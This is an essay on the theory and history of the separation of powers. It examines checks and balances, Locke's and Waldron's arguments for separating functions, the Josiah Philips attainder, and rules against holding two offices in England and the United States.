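The Constitution does not mention courts refusing to apply a statute. Hamilton defended the practice in Federalist 78 as ordinary judging, because a court that faces two conflicting laws has to decide which one binds. The rule that both houses must pass a bill also gives no branch a share in another's function, since it divides lawmaking within Congress.

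Most of these checks are powers to stop something. The president can veto a bill but not replace it, and the Senate can reject a nominee but not choose another. The impeachment trial departs furthest from separation of functions, because the Senate does all the judicial work, from hearing the evidence to reaching the verdict. The framers limited this power by allowing only two penalties, removal from office and disqualification from future office.

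The checks also require separate persons. If the same people sat in the Senate and the cabinet, they would be consenting to their own treaties. Federalist 51 therefore argues for all three ideals together. Separate functions give each department powers of its own, separate persons give it officials to defend those powers, and checks give those officials the means to do so.

### The objection, and an amendment that failed

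Pennsylvania's Radicals were among the Constitution's first opponents. The "Centinel" essays, which began to appear in Philadelphia in October 1787, are usually attributed to Samuel Bryan, George Bryan's son. Centinel thought that most people do not follow government closely, so they will know whom to blame only if the government is simple. If several bodies share each decision, he argued, some voters will blame the Senate, others the House and others the president, and none of the three will be held to account. Pennsylvania's single house had at least made it obvious who was responsible.

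The delegates who had voted against ratification in Pennsylvania's convention published their dissent that December. William Findley and John Smilie, who had been in the Council of Censors' minority in January 1784, signed it. The dissent objected that the Senate would have legislative, executive and judicial powers. Senators who had approved an official's appointment would also be the judges if that official was impeached, which united "the characters of judge and party". The complaint is a good one on the critics' own terms, and Madison's test of whole powers does not resolve it, because the senators would have a stake in the outcome of the trial however small their share of executive power.

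Modern scholars have taken up both sides. *Checks, Not Balances*, a *Texas Law Review* article, reconstructs the Federalist reply. Supporters of the Constitution doubted that anyone could define legislative and executive power precisely, and doubted even more that definitions would restrain ambitious officials. They wanted to divide the ability to act, so that no branch could decide alone. On this theory, a branch violates the separation of powers only when it comes to dominate another. Carrington, by contrast, thinks the founders saw the three functions as natural divisions of political power, kept them as the foundation, and added checks because the foundation had proved unstable without them. He concedes that the lines are hard to draw, and quotes Madison's admission in Federalist 37 that no one had yet defined the three provinces of government with enough certainty.

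Madison's conduct in Congress fits Carrington's reading better. On 8 June 1789, when he introduced the amendments that became the Bill of Rights, he also proposed one declaring the powers "appropriated to the departments to which they are respectively distributed". It barred each branch from exercising powers that the Constitution vested in another. The wording closely follows the Massachusetts clause. In the House debate that August, Roger Sherman of Connecticut called the amendment unnecessary, since the Constitution already assigned each branch its business. Madison answered that the people would welcome it and that it might help to settle doubts of interpretation. The House passed it as the sixteenth of seventeen articles, but the Senate rejected it on 7 September.

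The Senate met behind closed doors, so nobody knows whether it thought the amendment redundant or dangerous. The amendment would not have removed the checks, because it protected powers as the Constitution "distributed" them, and the Constitution gave the veto to the president and impeachment trials to the Senate. It might have affected cases the text does not settle, by giving judges an explicit clause for striking down statutes that mixed functions in new ways. Without that clause, American courts have inferred their separation rules from the structure of the Constitution and the clauses that assign power to each branch.

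### When officials use their checks

Federalist 51 requires that officials have both the means and the motive to resist encroachment by other branches, and a government can lack either. Virginia's judges may well have resented the legislature, but they had no means of resisting it. Pennsylvania's censors had a few means of resistance, including the power to order impeachments, but each party wanted to use them only against the other.

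In *Separation of Powers and Political Accountability* (1997), the economists Torsten Persson, Gérard Roland and Guido Tabellini modelled the conditions under which dividing power protects voters. In their model, politicians can divert public money to themselves, and voters can punish them only by voting them out. In a simplified version with one ruler, the state's resources are worth 1 each year, and the ruler can either seize everything and lose office or take a smaller amount *r* every year and stay. If the ruler values next year's gains at a fraction δ of this year's, staying is worth *r*/(1 − δ). The ruler will stay only if this is at least 1, so *r* has to be at least 1 − δ. With δ at 0.9, voters lose at least a tenth of the state's resources every year, and a stricter voting rule would lead the ruler to take everything.

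In the model, dividing the ruler in two without adding checks can leave voters worse off. Suppose two bodies can each draw freely on the same treasury. Voters must leave each body enough to discourage it from taking everything the other has left. With the same numbers, each body takes about 9 per cent, so voters lose about 18 per cent instead of 10.

The voters do better under a different procedure, in which one body proposes the size of the budget, the other proposes how to spend it, and nothing passes unless both agree. The body that sets the total has no reason to inflate it, because the other body would keep the surplus while both faced angry voters. It therefore holds the total down, which leaves less to steal. The result depends on the bodies having opposed interests and needing each other's consent. If they could secretly agree to share the proceeds, they would in effect be a single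 ruler again.

The model assumes the opposition of interests that Madison hoped to create by design. Whether real officials are loyal to their institutions is an empirical question, and Aziz Huq's review essay *Separation of Powers Metatheory* treats it as one of the basic disagreements in the field. He writes that it matters a great deal whether officials are moved by law, partisan ambition, loyalty to their institution or the wish to defend their turf. He cites the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule, who hold that the system has collapsed because Madison was wrong to assume that ambitious officials would support the power of their institutions.

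The law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes gave the most influential account of what went wrong in *Separation of Parties, Not Powers* (2006). Members of Congress need to win elections, and their prospects depend much more on how their party is doing than on how powerful Congress is. National parties appeared within a few years of the founding, and since then a legislator from the president's party has usually had more reason to help the president than to resist him. When one party holds both houses and the presidency, the checks remain in the Constitution, but Congress has less reason, or none, to use them against the president. When different parties hold them, the branches compete as Madison expected, but out of party rivalry. Levinson and Pildes therefore treat the United States as having two systems of government that alternate with election results. They propose, among other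 remedies, giving the minority party rights such as the power to start investigations, because it has a motive to check the president.

Evidence on how far this goes is mixed. The political scientists David Epstein and Sharyn O'Halloran found that in the decades after the Second World War Congress gave executive agencies less discretion when the other party held the presidency, as the theory predicts. But David Mayhew counted major congressional investigations of the executive from 1946 to 1990 and found them about as common under one-party control as under divided control. Parties were looser then than they are now, so his result may not hold for later Congresses, but it shows that a legislature can still investigate an executive of its own party. A legislature can also block its own party's president, as the Senate did in 1937 when, with an overwhelming Democratic majority, it stopped Franklin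 Roosevelt's plan to add justices to the Supreme Court. Parties can weaken institutional loyalty without eliminating it, and it is probably strongest among judges, who have life tenure and so do not need a party's help.

### Has separation alone "uniformly failed"?

Vile concludes that the separation of powers, "standing alone as a theory of government", has uniformly failed to provide a basis for an effective and stable political system. He has few cases to go on: England in the 1650s, some of the American states after 1776, and France in the 1790s. Nearly all were in the middle of a war or a revolution. Pennsylvania was further handicapped by the test oaths in its constitution, which kept many of the constitution's opponents out of government and, according to PHMC's commentary, encouraged one-party rule. An assembly without an effective opposition might have governed badly under any constitution.

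The word "uniformly" seems too strong given Vermont's history. Vermont copied Pennsylvania's constitution in 1777, with a single house and a Council of Censors, and Vile counts it as the other pure case. It kept the single house until 1836 and, as Meader records, the censors until 1869. Its early censors found abuses much like Pennsylvania's, including statutes that set aside court judgments. Later versions of the constitution allowed the governor and his council to hold a bill over to the next session, a mild check. Virginia's constitution of 1776 also lasted more than fifty years. Both states' histories support the claim that a legislature without strong checks will decide other people's cases when it wants to, but not the broader claim that such a government must collapse.

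That narrower claim is the better supported of the two, but defenders of strict separation can reply that Pennsylvania and Virginia never really tried the doctrine, because their legislatures controlled the judges' pay or tenure. If independent judges guard the boundaries, the boundaries may hold without any general blending of powers. Martin Redish and Elizabeth Cisar (1991), whom Huq quotes, propose that when a branch's act is challenged, a court should ask only whether the act falls within the definition of that branch's power. The Constitution gives federal judges the security that Pennsylvania's judges lacked, so the proposal has a better chance of working now than it would have had in 1784.

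But a court that can disable a statute is itself a strong check, so the reply changes the pure doctrine more than it defends it. The reply does support a system with that single check. If Hamilton was right that a court is only judging when it refuses to apply an unconstitutional law, the check borrows little or nothing from the other branches. Such a system would keep functions more separate than the federal one does. Its weakness is that judges have no force of their own, can act only when someone brings a case, and have to apply definitions of the branches' powers that Madison thought nobody had managed to write.

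Defenders can add Centinel's point that voters can hold a simple government responsible more easily than a complicated one. Pennsylvania tested this too, since its voters could replace the whole assembly every October. They changed the party in power more than once, and each party went on deciding private cases. Voters could punish an assembly for a policy most of them disliked, but elections did little to protect a person who had lost a lawsuit because the other side had friends in the assembly.

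## Why keep rule-making apart from rule-application

Pennsylvania's critics objected mostly that its assembly showed favouritism when it decided lawsuits. But a fair-minded assembly could have decided them well, and it knew better than any judge what it had meant by its own statutes, so the critics needed another reason why the people who make a rule should not also apply it. John Locke had offered one in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1690).

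### Locke's argument from temptation

Locke wanted a large assembly to make the laws and then disperse. Waldron thinks highly of his case for keeping that assembly away from enforcement, because it supports separating functions in particular and not just spreading power around. The argument has four steps:

1. Lawmakers who go home after the session have to live under the laws they have made.
2. People who expect to live under a law have a reason to make it mild and useful. Locke called this "a new and near tie upon them".
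3. Lawmakers who also control prosecutions or trials can exempt themselves and their friends, so they lose that reason.
4. Therefore anyone who relies on this tie to prevent oppressive laws must keep lawmakers out of enforcement and judging.

Suppose an assembly votes to lodge soldiers in private houses. A member with spare rooms will want the law to limit the number of soldiers and pay the householder. If the members also choose the houses, they can pass a harsh law and send every soldier to other people's houses.

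The argument requires separate persons as well as separate functions, since Locke worried that "the same Persons" would both make and execute the laws. But it gives no reason to separate judges from the executive, because it requires only that lawmakers control neither.

Even where it applies, the safeguard is imperfect. A fanatical lawmaker may be glad to suffer under his own law, as when someone who thinks plays are sinful closes the theatres and gives up the theatre himself. Lawmakers can also write a general rule around a category such as race or sex that excludes them, as when an assembly of men bars wives from owning property. And where lawmakers and officials belong to the same party, the officials may spare their allies even if no one holds both posts.

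Locke also assumed that lawmakers return to ordinary life, which is less true of members who sit for decades. Pennsylvania's term limits ensured that they did, yet members could still favour their friends in lawsuits. That fits Locke's third step, though it doesn't show whether Pennsylvania's laws became harsher as a result.

### Montesquieu's missing reasons

Montesquieu gave less of an argument than his fame suggests. In his chapter on England he warned repeatedly that uniting the powers destroys liberty, but Waldron finds that most of his reasons are tautologies. If the same body judged and legislated, Montesquieu wrote, its power over citizens would be arbitrary, "for the judge would be the legislator". Waldron objects that this only restates that the powers would be united. Montesquieu also feared that a monarch or senate that makes tyrannical laws will carry them out tyrannically, but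 he did not explain why those who make such laws are more likely than anyone else to enforce them that way. Locke's argument would explain it, though Waldron thinks a reader has to do "an awful lot of construction" to find that argument in Montesquieu. Madison quoted these passages in Federalist 47 and said that Montesquieu had explained some of his reasons more fully elsewhere, but did not say where.

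The charge is a little too harsh. Thomas Hobbes, who wanted a single sovereign to hold all power, supplies the step that Montesquieu left out. Hobbes argued that a sovereign cannot be subject to his own laws, because he can repeal them whenever they trouble him: "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". A judge who can change the law in the middle of a case is not bound by it either, because when the accused points to the words of the rule, the judge can alter them.

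Elsewhere Montesquieu gave a smaller reason that is not circular. If a king tried cases himself and let a man go, nobody would know whether he had acquitted the man or pardoned him. Montesquieu also described what he took to be justice in Turkey, where a pasha ends a dispute by having the parties beaten and sending them home. This is a European stereotype, but Waldron thinks it shows what troubled Montesquieu. The pasha holds all the powers, and it does not occur to him that hearing a case, deciding it and punishing someone are different acts.

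### Articulated governance

Waldron builds his argument on a story about Voltaire that the English lawyer A. V. Dicey told to illustrate the rule of law. Servants lured Voltaire away from a duke's table and beat him while the nobleman they served looked on. When Voltaire complained, he was imprisoned in the Bastille.

Waldron argues that even if Voltaire had deserved the thrashing, we would still want a statute, passed well beforehand, that prohibited what he had done and made a beating the penalty. We would also want a hearing where he could face his accusers and give his side, then a formal decision about how and when to carry out the sentence, with time for an appeal.

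Waldron follows this articulated governance from proposal to enforcement. For a law against selling underweight bread, representatives first debate whether the state should punish short weight at all, then settle on a wording and vote. The government publishes the law to bakers and to the inspectors who will enforce it. Bakers buy better scales, and inspectors work out how to test loaves. An inspector accuses a particular baker only after these steps. If the two cannot settle the matter, a court hears it, and the baker can dispute both the weight of the loaf and the meaning of the law, for example whether a loaf counts as underweight once it has cooled and dried. The court decides, and officials carry out its order. Waldron divides the process into ten parts but says the number does not matter.

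At successive stages the baker can lobby against the bill, change how she bakes, contest the facts or argue about the wording. Waldron connects these opportunities with liberty, dignity and respect, because they let people absorb a rule into their lives before anyone uses force on them. Waldron writes of channelling power, which does not necessarily reduce what government may do. A state that went through every stage could still punish bakers severely.

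Even a leader who won an election by promising to punish dishonest bakers needs a law and a hearing before he punishes one. Here the separation of functions overlaps with the rule of law, the ideal that officials act against people only under existing law and through proper procedures. Waldron does not treat the two as the same, since the rule of law includes other requirements. His sequence of stages has exceptions, as when police arrest a suspect before any court has heard the case, and he allows departures from legal process for a very good reason.

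### Three kinds of work

Separate stages are not enough if each institution merely signs the same order. Suppose a legislature, a court and a president had each approved the thrashing of Voltaire by name. Their agreement would satisfy checks and balances, but nobody would have asked whether the state should beat anyone for such an offence. Waldron's second claim is therefore that each function has its own integrity. The legislature should consider the general question without addressing Voltaire's case, the court should decide how the law applies to him, and the executive should plan and carry out enforcement.

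Each function of government can distort the others. In the Soviet Union, party officials told judges by telephone how to decide cases. In *Liversidge v Anderson* (1942), a British wartime case, Lord Atkin accused his fellow judges of being "more executive minded than the executive" when a person's liberty was at stake. If judges make new law while deciding a case, the parties learn the rule only when the court applies it to them.

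Waldron finds it harder to show that the executive's work suffers when judicial or legislative procedures are imposed on it. Generals complain that nobody can hold hearings on a battlefield, and administrators would act slowly if they had to debate every policy again as a parliament does. He admits that neither example is perfect. The claim about integrity is also less secure than the claim about stages, because some judicial law-making is unavoidable. A defender would have to say, as Kavanagh does, that judges make law in a more limited way than legislators.

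### The attainder of Josiah Philips

A bill of attainder conflicts with both of Waldron's claims. Colonial Williamsburg, the Virginia history museum, defines it as a conviction by a legislature instead of a court for a capital offence. In 1777 Josiah Philips, a labourer from Princess Anne County in Virginia, began raiding people who supported the Revolution. His gang of labourers and escaped slaves hid in the Great Dismal Swamp, according to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 80*, and people thought it had murdered a militia captain.

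Thomas Jefferson wrote the bill against Josiah Phillips and his gang, dated 28 May 1778. In the preamble to the *Bill to Attaint Josiah Phillips*, he accuses them of levying war on Virginia by murdering people, burning houses and laying waste to farms. He also objects that outlawing them by the usual procedure would cause delays. The legislature passed the bill, and Governor Patrick Henry issued it in June. The act made it lawful for anyone, "with or without orders, to pursue and slay the said Josiah Philips" (quoted in *Bill of Attainder Targeting Josiah Phillips*).

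Locke's safeguard, that legislators must live under the laws they make, could not restrain the legislators who passed this law, because it named Philips and they knew it would never apply to them. The legislature also settled questions that belonged to a court, such as whether Philips had killed anyone and whether a gang's raids amounted to war against the state. Because the act extended to members of the gang whom it did not name, an armed neighbour would have to decide for himself who belonged to it. The legislature could also pass the act without debating when, in general, Virginia should let private citizens kill suspected raiders.

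If Philips was a bandit who had received what international law allowed, as Patrick Henry later argued in the best defence of the act, Virginia's militia could have fought him as it fought other armed enemies, and nobody needed to convict him. If he was a criminal, he should have had a trial. Speed is a better excuse, since the state was at war and the courts were slow, but the legislature could have shortened the procedure for outlawing any armed gang. Its members would then have had to consider that the law might someday be used against their own relatives, and a court would still have applied it.

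Once Virginia had Philips in custody, the ordinary procedure turned out to be available. According to the history blog Executed Today, Attorney General Edmund Randolph chose not to use the attainder, and Philips was hanged after an ordinary prosecution. The jurist St. George Tucker gave a different account, in which the judges refused to enforce the act. Steilen (2017), in *The Josiah Philips Attainder and the Institutional Structure of the American Revolution*, suggests that Tucker may have been led to this account by Henry's claim, which raised difficult questions about Philips's legal status.

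Randolph, the former attorney general, conceded in his *Revolutionary History of Virginia* that virtuous men had written the act of attainder, but he thought their virtue made the precedent more dangerous. He condemned attainder for "confounding" judicial with legislative authority, in defiance of Virginia's bill of rights. Jefferson was still defending the act in 1815, although he had complained long before that the same legislature decided disputes that belonged to the courts. The US Constitution forbids both Congress and the states to pass bills of attainder.

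Steilen (2016) argues in *Bills of Attainder* that an attainder is better understood as a summary form of legal process than as legislation that punishes someone without judicial process, which is the usual definition. If he is right, the ban on attainders could extend to a president or an agency that punished people summarily, even though neither passes bills. His reading suits Waldron's argument about stages, since a person denied a hearing suffers the same loss whoever denies it.

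### Separation in thought

Locke distinguished the executive power from what he called the federative power, which covers war, peace and treaties, but he gave both to the same people. He thought two independent commanders of one public force would sooner or later cause "disorder and ruin". He also thought standing laws could direct foreign affairs much less than they direct domestic enforcement. Waldron concludes that someone who holds both powers has to be especially clear about which one he is using, or the freedom he needs abroad will spread to his treatment of people at home.

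Waldron calls this separation in thought and illustrates it with an example from Northern Ireland. During the Troubles, judges in the "Diplock courts" often tried criminal cases without juries. A scrupulous judge would direct himself on the law as he would have directed a jury, then make separate findings of fact, and consider the sentence only after finding the defendant guilty. Another judge might merge these steps into a single impression that the man was guilty and deserved ten years. Waldron admits that the analogy is imperfect, since the roles of judge and jury both belong to a court.

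Absolute rulers can differ in how far they separate the functions of government. One kind punishes whoever displeases him and barely distinguishes finding the facts from inflicting the penalty. Hobbes's sovereign also holds undivided power, but he is mostly of a second kind, who publishes laws before he uses force and sets up courts to apply them. His subjects are better off because they know the law in advance, can plan their lives around it, and will usually get a hearing.

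Waldron concedes that separating the functions in thought is not enough, and cites Hobbes as evidence. Hobbes wrote that whoever holds the sword must also judge when to use it, which removes the difference between judging and enforcing. He also argued that a sovereign is not bound by his own laws because he could repeal them, which treats breaking a law as the same as changing it. If a theorist could not keep the functions apart on paper, an angry ruler is unlikely to do so in practice. Waldron therefore thinks the tradition was wise to insist on separate institutions, offices and staff.

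Kavanagh relies more than Waldron does on people keeping their roles separate in their own minds. She argues that one person may hold two roles if he keeps them distinct and conventions of self-restraint support him. How far we can rely on this depends partly on what outsiders can check. If a judge writes down his directions and findings, an appeal court can examine them, but a ruler's subjects cannot test his assurance that he thought about the law before consulting his own interest.

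### Which ideal has value for its own sake?

Locke's argument, like Madison's case for checks, is about results. So are several of the reasons Waldron lists for dividing power: officials with less power can do less damage, competition between centres of power may be healthy, and a citizen turned away by one office can appeal to another. Waldron also gives a symbolic reason, that Americans did not want any body to have the sovereignty of the British Parliament.

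The philosopher Philip Pettit ties the division and checking of power more closely to freedom. He defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has the capacity to interfere in your life at will. A slave whose kindly master never gives an order is still unfree, because the master could start tomorrow. Dividing and checking power removes that capacity from rulers, and Pettit holds that such institutions make up people's freedom rather than cause it, as antibodies make up a body's immunity. Bowie, in *The Separation-Of-Powers Counterrevolution*, counts non-domination among the aims of English separation theory, along with the rule of law and political equality. People usually defend checks only by their results. Pettit's argument is an exception, but even in his argument, freedom is what ultimately has value.

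| Ideal | Argument for it | Kind of value |
|---|---|---|
| Separation of functions | Locke: lawmakers will make milder laws | Means |
| Separation of functions | Waldron: power reaches people through a rule, a hearing and then enforcement | Part of respectful rule |
| Separation of persons | Locke and Waldron: officials face less temptation and keep the stages distinct | Means |
| Checks and balances | Madison: each branch can resist encroachment | Means |
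| Division of power, with checks | Pettit: nobody can interfere at will | Part of freedom |

The strongest claim to value beyond results is Waldron's claim for the separation of functions. To test whether that value comes from dignity and respect, suppose a government is deciding which of its own empty warehouses to repaint. It could pass a general law on repainting, hold a hearing for each warehouse and only then send in the painters, but nobody would be better treated. The stages gain their value when the decision is about a person, as we should expect if the value comes from that person's dignity. So the baker's hearing matters as part of treating her with respect, and strictly speaking its value is not intrinsic.

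Even this value comes directly from the stages and only indirectly from separate institutions. If a single judge could be relied on never to confuse her roles, she could take the baker through the whole sequence alone. Waldron divides the stages among institutions because he expects real rulers to backslide, which is a prediction about conduct. A defender of separate institutions can answer that it is insulting to have your accuser as your judge, however fair he turns out to be. That seems right about accusers but less convincing about legislators, since a baker might not feel insulted if the judge had also voted for the law on bread.

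When Madison wrote in Federalist 47 that the maxim of separated powers had "intrinsic value", he probably meant that it was sound on its merits as well as having famous supporters. The same sentence calls the maxim "stamped with the authority of more enlightened patrons of liberty", and a coin has both a stamp and an intrinsic value, the worth of its metal. The phrase therefore does not settle whether separation is valuable in itself. Madison's definition of tyranny in the next sentence could support a stronger reading close to Pettit's, on which a ruler with all the powers is a tyrant however gently he rules. But Madison moved straight on to the "dangerous tendency" of mixing powers, and Waldron points out that he never explained how separation preserves liberty.

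### Bentham, Posner and Vermeule, and Barber

Jeremy Bentham, the founder of utilitarianism, complained that Montesquieu's discussion was "destitute of all reference to the greatest happiness of the greatest number". In one of Bentham's examples, a cadi, or Ottoman judge, has a baker hanged because his bread is underweight. If the cadi means to warn other bakers, Bentham wrote, the hanging is itself "a sort of law" against short weight. On this view, a ruler can legislate, judge and punish in one act, and we should ask only whether people end up happier.

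One can reply by Bentham's own standard that the other bakers have to guess whether the man died for the weight of his bread, its price or his manners, and will worry about all three. A published rule would prevent that worry and save the first baker's life. But this reply justifies the stages only as far as they make people happier, so Bentham would skip a hearing whenever it did more harm than good. Waldron would still hold the hearing, because he values the stages as part of the end and not only as a means to it.

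Posner and Vermeule, the critics of Madison's theory of ambition, describe the separation of powers as being in "an enfeebled old age". They hold that we have no duty to do what we cannot do, so there is no point in mourning an arrangement that modern government has outgrown. Carolan, in *Revitalising the social foundations of the separation of powers*, gives reasons to take them seriously. He argues that the traditional doctrine divides government by the stages of making and applying law, but much of the power that administrators now exercise through broad discretion, and that leaders exercise through their parties and direct appeals to the public, never passes through those stages.

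Waldron grants that the principle may be dying, but he replies that we still need to know what we are losing, because the danger of undifferentiated power remains even if the remedy has failed. His account of agencies gives him a better reply. Posner and Vermeule mainly criticize Madison's checks, and the separation of functions does not depend on a strong Congress. It can survive within an administration, as it does in New York's restaurant inspections. Carolan's point about informal influence is harder to answer, because a hearing officer cannot review a phone call she doesn't know about.

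*Prelude to the Separation of Powers* (Barber 2001) places "the efficient allocation of function to form" at the core of the doctrine, meaning that each task should go to the kind of body best suited to it. In a later chapter, *The Separation of Powers*, Barber rejects accounts that make liberty the purpose, because he thinks they rest on an unattractive view of the state. He argues that institutions with different skills are suited to identifying different parts of the common good, and that the constitution should combine their contributions. Vile finds a simple version of the efficiency argument in Locke, who thought an assembly too large and slow for the constant work of enforcing laws.

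Urbina and Recabarren, reviewing Barber's *The Principles of Constitutionalism*, reply that the state has enormous power however it is described, and that rulers have often abused it. Barber's criticism is also weaker against Waldron than against those who want separation in order to limit government, because Waldron's stages channel power without necessarily reducing it. Efficiency does not easily explain what was wrong with the attainder of Philips, since Virginia's legislators may have been well informed about the raids and a hearing would have taken time. Barber could say that a legislature is bad at finding facts about individuals and will sooner or later condemn an innocent man. That is a good reason to prefer courts, but it depends on courts being better at finding those facts, and Philips would have had a claim to a hearing even if they were not.

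## Rules against holding two offices

Waldron would rather give the stages of government to different people than trust one official to keep them apart in his own mind. Many constitutions achieve part of this with an incompatibility rule, a legal ban on holding two named offices at once. Early rules of this kind had the more immediate purpose of stopping kings from buying the loyalty of members of Parliament.

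### The English ban

After the Revolution of 1688 the Crown needed votes in Parliament and still had paid posts, pensions and titles to give away. *One Person, One Office* (Calabresi and Larsen, 1994) describes a generation of young men who entered the Commons to make their fortunes from such posts. According to the Hansard Society, the House had already resolved in December 1680 that any member who accepted a paid Crown post would lose his seat.

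The Act of Settlement of 1701 went further by barring anyone who held an office of profit under the king, or drew a pension from him, from serving in the Commons. The ban was due to begin when the House of Hanover came to the throne, but Parliament dropped it before then. *The Treasury*, a history of Britain's finance ministry, explains that the disadvantages of excluding all the great officers of state soon became clear. The Commons would have had no ministers present to question.

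Parliament adopted a compromise in 1705 and re-enacted it in 1707. Only the holders of certain listed offices, and of any paid office created after 25 October 1705, were barred from the Commons altogether. A member who became a minister gave up his seat and fought a by-election to win it back, so his voters decided whether he could serve the Crown as well as them. The House of Lords Library reports that accountability to voters became the main argument for these by-elections as royal influence faded. Parliament abolished them in 1926 as outdated and a hindrance to effective government.

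Britain still keeps a partial separation of persons. The *House of Commons Disqualification Act 1975* bars civil servants and the holders of listed judicial offices from the Commons, while the ministers who head the executive continue to sit there. This is one answer to Vile's question about who may belong to two branches.

### The American clause

Royal governors in the American colonies bought support in the same way, and neither English law applied to them. After independence, every state constitution except those of New York and South Carolina strictly barred legislators from executive office. Article I, section 6 of the US Constitution bars anyone who holds an office under the United States from being a member of either house of Congress "during his Continuance in Office". George Mason of Virginia called the ban "the corner-stone on which our liberties depend".

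The clause was a compromise between delegates who wanted a stricter ban and delegates who wanted none. A member of Congress who accepts an executive post has to resign the seat, and cannot win it back while keeping the post, as a British minister could. The same section stops members from taking civil offices that Congress created, or whose pay it raised, during their term. The delegates argued almost entirely about corruption, and only Elbridge Gerry mentioned keeping the branches distinct.

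Calabresi and Larsen give the clause a C+ as a measure against corruption. A member of Congress who hopes for an executive post would have to give up a seat to take it, and is unlikely to get one. Of 357 representatives who left the House between 1966 and 1974, four went straight to federal executive office. But presidents can still please members by appointing their relatives and friends.

### Did the clause keep parliamentary government out?

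In a parliamentary system, the government stays in office only while the legislature supports it. Calabresi and Larsen claim that the incompatibility clause "almost single handedly" prevented such a system from emerging in the United States.

They start from the weakness of the president's formal powers, counting eight against eighteen for Congress. Most of his influence comes from choosing, directing and dismissing the officials who run the departments. He also needs Congress to pass his programme. If members could keep their seats while serving in the cabinet, the most powerful of them would demand to run departments in return for their support. A secretary of defence who also chaired the Senate's Armed Services Committee would keep his power in the Senate even if the president dismissed him. In time a cabinet of such people would run the government, and the president could no longer draw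 up a budget or propose policies independently of Congress.

Calabresi and Larsen regard the congressional committees that oversee each department as the "stunted growths" of parliamentary ministries, because the Incompatibility Clause stopped them from developing further. The framers had meant the clause to protect Congress from the president, but on this account it did more to protect the president from Congress.

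The main difficulty for this argument is that some countries combine the ban with parliamentary government. Luxembourg, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden bar ministers from holding seats in parliament, as Calabresi and Larsen acknowledge in a footnote, but political scientists class these countries as parliamentary because their ministers take part in debates and answer to parliament.

Article 23 of France's 1958 constitution requires members of parliament who become ministers to give up their seats. Charles de Gaulle wanted the rule to secure his ministers' loyalty, since a minister without a seat had more to lose by breaking with the government. But the government still depended on the support of the National Assembly. When the Socialist president, François Mitterrand, faced a conservative majority there in 1986, he appointed the conservative leader, Jacques Chirac, as prime minister and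 gave up control of domestic policy.

Calabresi and Larsen use Mitterrand's position to show what an American president without the clause might have become, and admit that the comparison is imperfect because France has its own ban, article 23. This weakens their argument more than they acknowledge. Mitterrand lost control because the Assembly could bring down a government, and article 23 did not prevent this. The US Congress has no such power, and can remove a president only by impeachment. New York's first constitution, of 1777, kept only the state treasurer out of the legislature, yet New York did not become parliamentary, perhaps because voters chose its governor separately.

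Still, having members of Congress in the cabinet would probably have made presidents less independent, though nobody can say by how much. Lloyd Cutler, White House counsel to Presidents Carter and Clinton, wanted to repeal the clause because he thought that cabinet members with seats in Congress would reduce distrust and deadlock between the branches. Calabresi and Larsen reply that the branches share power in the way the United States and the Soviet Union shared nuclear weapons, each deterring the other from overreaching. If the power to dismiss a government matters more than whether its ministers sit in the legislature, repeal would bring less of both the harmony Cutler hoped for and the danger Calabresi and Larsen feared.

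### What the clause leaves open

The clause covers only members of Congress, so a judge may also hold executive office. John Marshall did so in 1801, when the Senate confirmed him as Chief Justice on 27 January and he stayed on as Secretary of State until 4 March. As Secretary he signed and sealed William Marbury's commission as a justice of the peace but failed to deliver it. Two years later, as Chief Justice, he wrote the opinion in Marbury's lawsuit over the commission, *Marbury v. Madison*, which became the leading authority for the courts' power to refuse to apply unconstitutional statutes.

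Marshall's overlap lasted five weeks, but earlier presidents had sent two sitting chief justices, John Jay and Oliver Ellsworth, abroad as special envoys. When the Senate debated Jay's mission to Britain in 1794, Aaron Burr objected that such posts exposed judges to the influence of the executive. The Senate approved Jay by eighteen votes to eight. Custom has since discouraged many such appointments that the rules allow. When Franklin Roosevelt offered Chief Justice Harlan Stone a place on a commission, Stone refused, and wrote that in the judgment of history Jay and Ellsworth had failed in the obligations of their office. But custom did not stop Harry Truman from making Justice Robert Jackson chief American prosecutor at the Nuremberg trials, which infuriated Stone.

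The clause also doesn't prevent one person from holding two posts in the same branch. As Calabresi and Larsen read the Constitution, someone could serve in the House and the Senate at the same time, and a president could put one person in charge of two departments. At least seventeen states forbid some double posts within their own executive branches. Vile's pure doctrine allows them, since it only bars a person from serving in more than one branch. Double posts within a branch can still matter, for instance when one post exists to inspect the work of the other.

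Even a clear breach of the clause is hard to take to court. An association of military reservists who opposed the Vietnam War sued because more than a hundred members of Congress were also in the military reserves. In *Schlesinger v. Reservists Committee to Stop the War* (1974), the Supreme Court held that the association could not bring the case because it had only a "generalized grievance" about the conduct of government, which it shared with every other citizen. The Court therefore did not decide whether a reserve commission was an office under the clause.

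Calabresi and Larsen think that a person whose liberty or property was at stake could object if the official acting against him also sat in Congress. This would seldom help, because most people who hold two offices never act against anyone so directly. In other cases, enforcement falls to the House and the Senate, which judge their own members' qualifications, and a house with dozens of military reservists in it has little reason to expel them.

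### What a second person adds

Vile observed that institutions can restrain one another a little even when they share staff. Suppose a city's restaurant appeals board has its own hearing room, its own rules of evidence and a duty to give written reasons, but the inspector who closed a kitchen also sits on the board. Replacing her on the board would supply the four marks of a distinct office-holder, which the rules cannot: separate judgment, interests, tenure and liability.

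If the inspector who decided that the chicken was unsafe also hears the appeal, the owner gets the same opinion twice. Another person may also make mistakes, but not necessarily the same ones. Suppose each of them misses one mistake in ten. If their errors are unrelated, both will miss only one mistake in a hundred, whereas the inspector reviewing her own work may still miss close to one in ten. Two people with the same training and prejudices would fall somewhere in between.

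Someone who holds two offices will tend to favour the more rewarding one, so Calabresi and Larsen conclude that an incompatibility rule protects the weaker of the two institutions. In 1787 the advocates of states' rights opposed a ban on holding state and federal office together because, without one, a state's officers could sit in the national government and defend the state there. Since then the federal government has outgrown the states, and forty-seven of the fifty state constitutions now bar federal officeholders from serving in the state legislature.

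Two officials have separate tenure when either can lose his post without the other losing his, and neither can dismiss the other. The English bench under James II shows why having many people in office is not enough. When James dismissed Sir Thomas Jones, a chief justice, he told him he was determined to have twelve judges of his opinion. The bench had twelve judges, and any who disagreed with the king could expect to be dismissed too. The Act of Settlement later let judges keep their posts as long as they behaved well.

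Finally, when different people hold the two offices, each is liable for his own acts. One can be sued, dismissed or jailed while the other goes free, so a subordinate has a reason to refuse an illegal order and a colleague has a reason to report it. Those reasons disappear when one person gives the order in one office and carries it out in the other.

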